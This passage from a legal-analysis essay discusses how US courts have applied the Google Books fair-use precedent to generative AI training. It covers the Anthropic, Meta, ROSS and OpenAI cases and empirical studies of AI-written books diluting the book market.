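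The following year, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon studied actual sales in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They and their coauthors examined 14,419 self-published genre novels that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each book through an AI detector and matched the book to daily sales records from a major publisher. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample but only about 12% of sales over their launch periods. But by the second quarter of 2026, they accounted for roughly 20% of all sales in the sample.

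Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that the number of books selling in a quarter grew about 19-fold while revenue grew about 9-fold. Those multiples overstate the growth, because the sample excludes books published before 2023 and so starts almost empty. It is fairer to compare what each new book earned around its launch, up to 90 days after going on sale. By that measure, average revenue for books with no detected AI text fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the eighth, which covers fantasy, the supernatural and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common.

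Dilution would produce that pattern, but the researchers call their comparisons associational, and one exception among the genres is weak evidence against other explanations. The detector may also have missed some AI text, since an earlier version caught only 3% of the fine-tuned passages in the 2025 experiment. The evidence has a further gap for a court, because the researchers did not establish which of the novels any developer had copied, or whether a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have produced the same flood.

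Evidence on Newhoff's broader fear, that authors will stop writing, is mixed. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel sampled about 333,000 Amazon e-books released since 2020 and measured use by the number of reader ratings. They found that monthly releases nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. In a revised version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they report that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text and that readers used those books less. Authors already publishing before the influx released more books afterward, and their output of books without AI held steady.

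Images may be different. Reimers and Waldfogel cite Goldberg and Lam (2025), who found that AI tools sharply displaced non-AI images in a large online marketplace. Steady output from novelists also does not mean steady income, since a writer may keep publishing for years after sales begin to fall.

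## How courts have applied Google Books to AI training

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco held within two days of each other that training generative models was fair use. Google Books did not bind either judge. In his brief in the OpenAI case, Sag writes that they announced no new rule and applied the principle behind Google Books and similar cases. His description fits most of what the judges wrote about training, but it fits less well with Judge William Alsup's ruling on pirated books or Judge Vince Chhabria's view of competing works.

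### Bartz v. Anthropic

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files in a permanent digital library and trained its models on selections from that library.

Alsup considered the training and the library separately. He found the training "transformative—spectacularly so" and compared the model to a person who reads books and then writes something new. He wrote that charging that person each time they drew on a book they had read would be "unthinkable". The authors did not allege that Claude had given anyone a copy of their work. Alsup likened Anthropic's output filters to Google's limits on snippets.

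He also excused the scanning of purchased books, because each scan replaced a printed copy that Anthropic then destroyed. But he ruled against Anthropic over the pirated copies, which it meant to keep indefinitely whether or not it trained on them. He distinguished this copying from Google's in Google Books, which he described as part of a tool that pointed to the works themselves. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

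Newhoff describes Google Books much as Alsup does, but Alsup used that description only against Anthropic's library. Alsup's defence of training depends on the comparison with a human reader, which does not come from Google Books. The comparison leaves out how the reader got the book, and Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic for keeping pirated copies.

### Kadrey v. Meta

The second case concerned Llama, Meta's family of language models. According to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, Meta tried to license books from publishers but gave up because it was harder than expected. Meta took books from online pirate libraries, and thirteen authors sued.

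Chhabria's reasoning about training is close to Leval's in Google Books. He found that people read books for entertainment and education, while Meta copied them to build a tool that performs many functions. He accepted the copying of whole books because models work better with more good text. The amount copied mattered little to him because Llama was unlikely to reproduce a meaningful amount of any plaintiff's book. Even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than 50 words. Google's fair use defense had depended on similar findings, that copying whole books served its purpose and that the public could see little of their text.

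Chhabria then considered market dilution. Leval's panel had asked whether the text Google displayed could substitute for the original books. Chhabria was willing to count competing AI-generated works even if they contained none of the plaintiffs' text. He expected that plaintiffs would often "decisively win the fourth factor" on this ground, and with it the case, though the harm would vary with the type of work. The thirteen authors lost because they had barely raised the argument and had no evidence for it, and Chhabria stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful in general.

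Alsup had rejected a similar argument, saying that teaching schoolchildren to write also leads to competing works. Chhabria rejected the comparison because teaching a child does not let one person produce countless books. Chhabria's answer fits the facts better, but it doesn't settle whether the law should count the harm from those competing works. Since Meta won, his remarks on market dilution did not affect the outcome, and no other judge has to follow them.

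### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to decide a case about AI training. On 29 September 2026, it ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a legal search company that had shut down in 2021. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

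Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. ROSS built a rival tool that took a lawyer's question in plain language and returned passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy. A contractor wrote some 25,000 memos to train the tool, each with a question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based the questions on thousands of headnotes, and the "great" passages were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

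ROSS argued that its copying was an intermediate step, as Google's had been, because no customer ever saw a headnote. Bibas ruled against ROSS in February 2025. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, complained that Bibas barely explained why Google Books and similar cases did not help ROSS. The closest Bibas came to an explanation was noting that ROSS found opinions in response to queries, much as Westlaw does.

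The appeals court dealt with the precedent more directly (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas ROSS sent nobody to Westlaw and hoped to replace it. The court accepted that using headnotes only for training was "arguably" a slight difference, but Westlaw and ROSS both used them to help researchers find law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS also didn't need the headnotes, since it could have written its questions from the opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. It held that the fourth factor also favoured Thomson Reuters, because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's market.

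Of the three rulings, the ROSS ruling comes closest to Newhoff's reading of Google Books. It also poses a problem for Sag's theory of non-expressive use. The theory would seem to protect ROSS, because its customers received only public court opinions. But the judges considered what the finished product was for, and they took competition from it into account even though it displayed none of the copied text.

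Montgomery-Reeves pointed out that ROSS's system was not generative, because it returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. Thomson Reuters had itself left room for fair use in other AI cases, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers nevertheless expected litigants to test the court's reasoning in the generative AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026) argued that the court's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

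Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The group also thinks the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

How worried a developer should be depends on the product. ROSS's tool did one job, and its executives wanted it to take customers from the company whose work ROSS had copied. A general chatbot has no single rival like that, but a music generator such as Udio also does one job, so it is easier to compare with ROSS's tool.

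### Newhoff's objections to the California rulings

Newhoff welcomed Chhabria's concern about dilution but thinks both California judges got the first factor wrong. On The Illusion of More, he calls their findings of transformative use "tautological", meaning that they lack proper analysis. He thinks the judges were impressed by a remarkable technology and treated it as transformative only because its purpose seemed different from the books'.

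The word is too strong, because both judges gave reasons. Alsup compared training with human learning, and Chhabria compared what books do with what language models do. But Chhabria's comparison is very general. If performing many functions counts as a purpose, almost any software has a different purpose from a novel. *Warhol* calls for a justification as well as a difference, and Newhoff's complaint is sound if he means that neither judge identified a justification as specific as Leval's in Google Books.

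He also thinks Chhabria contradicted himself by finding both a different purpose and competing works. For a general-purpose model, the two findings are compatible because the statute treats purpose and market effect as separate factors. Suppose a developer copies a romance novel to build a chatbot that people mostly use to edit emails and translate documents, but a few customers use it to publish thousands of romances. The developer's purpose has not changed, but its copying has still made the competing romances possible.

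Google Books offers some support for this. The panel accepted that poor security might have defeated Google's defence because hackers could have released the scans, even though Google did not store them for that purpose. An effect can therefore count even when it is unrelated to the copier's purpose. But the hackers would have released the authors' own text, and the new romances may contain none of it. Chhabria still needed a reason to count that kind of competition, and he relied on the scale of the output and the fact that developers train their models on the expression in the books.

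Newhoff's objection is stronger against a specialised product. If a company copies songs to build a machine that makes nothing but songs, a judge can find a new purpose in the copying only by ignoring what the machine is for. The Third Circuit refused to ignore the purpose of ROSS's product when it assessed the training.

### The OpenAI litigation

Judge Sidney Stein is handling the New York suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have asked him for summary judgment, and the motions were still pending in November 2026. Google Books binds him, but he has to decide whether it covers training, since Leval's panel considered only a search tool.

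The federal government wants Stein to hold that AI training is fair use. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, the U.S. Department of Justice wrote that a ruling against training would harm national security, innovation and competition. Its legal argument relies on Google Books throughout. Leval's panel examined search, snippets and library downloads separately, and the department asks Stein to examine training separately too. It argues that training cannot supply a substitute because it shows the public nothing. In the department's view, a chatbot answer that reproduces an article would raise a separate question, and one that merely competes with the article would not count against fair use, because nobody can own a genre.

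The department therefore thinks Chhabria wrongly merged training and output into one use. Its own position is at least consistent, since it separates the two under both factors. The Google Books search function, which the panel readily approved, is also a reasonable parallel for training alone, because neither displays any of the author's text.

But the department goes too far when it calls possible future outputs "simply not relevant" to training. Leval's panel did not hold that Google could lawfully scan books regardless of what it later displayed. The department itself quotes Leval's condition that a transformative purpose may not protect a copier who provides text as "a competing substitute".

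The department also gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It claims that, on Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published. This misdescribes the theory, under which dilution would make the original copying unfair because of its likely effects but would not create a new debt with each later work. A judge could also distinguish one teenager from a product that millions of people use.

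ROSS cited the government's statement to the Third Circuit, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support ROSS's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled for Thomson Reuters within the month. Stein does not have to follow that decision or the department's view.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, filed a brief on the other side in October 2026. In it, the Alliance devotes a section to distinguishing Google Books and accuses the defendants of trying to extract "categorical holdings where there are none". The criticism is fair against anyone who cites the case as a general licence to copy, because Leval often tied his approval to how snippet view worked. The Alliance also contends that *Warhol* significantly undermines the fair use decisions OpenAI cites. This argument is less persuasive for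 Google Books, because the panel had already required a justification for the copying.

Stein also has to consider an issue that the California judges did not, the New York Times's allegation that OpenAI's models can generate portions of its articles. OpenAI says it has taken steps to prevent substantial reproduction, and the Justice Department calls such outputs anomalous. If the plaintiffs can show that the models give readers enough of the original text to replace it, they can win on substitution as Leval understood it, without relying on dilution.

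### Whether developers must pay for a licence

Newhoff's remaining objection to the California rulings concerns unpaid licence fees. Both judges held that authors could not count lost licence fees for training as market harm, because of a familiar concern about circularity. Every defendant who claims fair use could have paid for permission, so if the missing fee always counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the plaintiff.

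Newhoff quotes Keith Kupferschmid, the Copyright Alliance's chief executive, who replies that the argument is circular only when the market is hypothetical. Developers already buy licences, and the Alliance's brief cites OpenAI's 2023 deals with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer, and a 2025 agreement between the New York Times and Amazon. Newhoff adds that Chhabria relied on a case about a school's use of music, in which the court denied copyright owners control over markets for "transformative uses". Newhoff therefore thinks a judge must show that training is transformative before dismissing the market for training licences.

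Sag questions whether the deals show that training requires permission, since a developer may pay to get material it could not otherwise access or to avoid a lawsuit. The Justice Department likewise notes that publishers can sell access to paywalled articles and live information even if training is fair use. Meta's abandoned talks with publishers are also ambiguous evidence, because Meta was willing to pay but found it impractical. Sag goes further and calls licensing at the scale of the internet impossible.

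The department takes no position on whether licensing is feasible, but it fears that only the largest technology companies could afford the fees. Chhabria was not persuaded by Meta's version of the public interest argument because he thought that developers would find a way to pay for books if they need them as badly as they claim.

The plaintiffs in New York have a helpful precedent in the Second Circuit's ruling against Texaco, an oil company whose researchers photocopied journal articles. The court counted lost licence fees against Texaco because publishers had already set up a workable way to buy permission. But in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), which Sag cites, the same court refused to count such fees against a publisher that reproduced concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. It found the use transformative and held that copyright owners cannot claim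 the fees from a transformative market, even if other people have paid them.

Kupferschmid's point is therefore incomplete in the court where it matters most. The existing deals could weigh heavily against fair use if Stein decides that training serves much the same purpose as the works, or is only slightly transformative. If he finds it highly transformative, *Bill Graham* gives him little basis for counting the lost fees.
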